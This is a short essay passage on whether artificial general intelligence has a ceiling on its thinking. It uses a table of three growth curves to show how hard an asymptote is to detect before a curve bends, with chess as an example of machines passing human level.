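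In *The Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis* (2025), the neurosurgeon Jeffrey Arle goes further than Ord and proposes a ceiling on the thinking of artificial general intelligence. On this kind of view, a machine's gains shrink as it approaches the maximum. The idea is coherent, and nothing in the record of AI rules it out.

It is very hard to find an asymptote before a curve starts to bend, though. Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first grow at nearly the same rate. One has a ceiling of 100, one has a ceiling of 1,000, and the third doubles every year without limit:

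| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

After three years, even a small measurement error would hide the differences between the three. After ten years, the first has almost stopped growing, but we still couldn't easily tell the other two apart unless we already knew how fast the third was supposed to grow. Machines have passed the best humans at chess without levelling off there, so we can rule out a ceiling at the human level for that task. But a higher ceiling might not have visibly affected any measurement so far.
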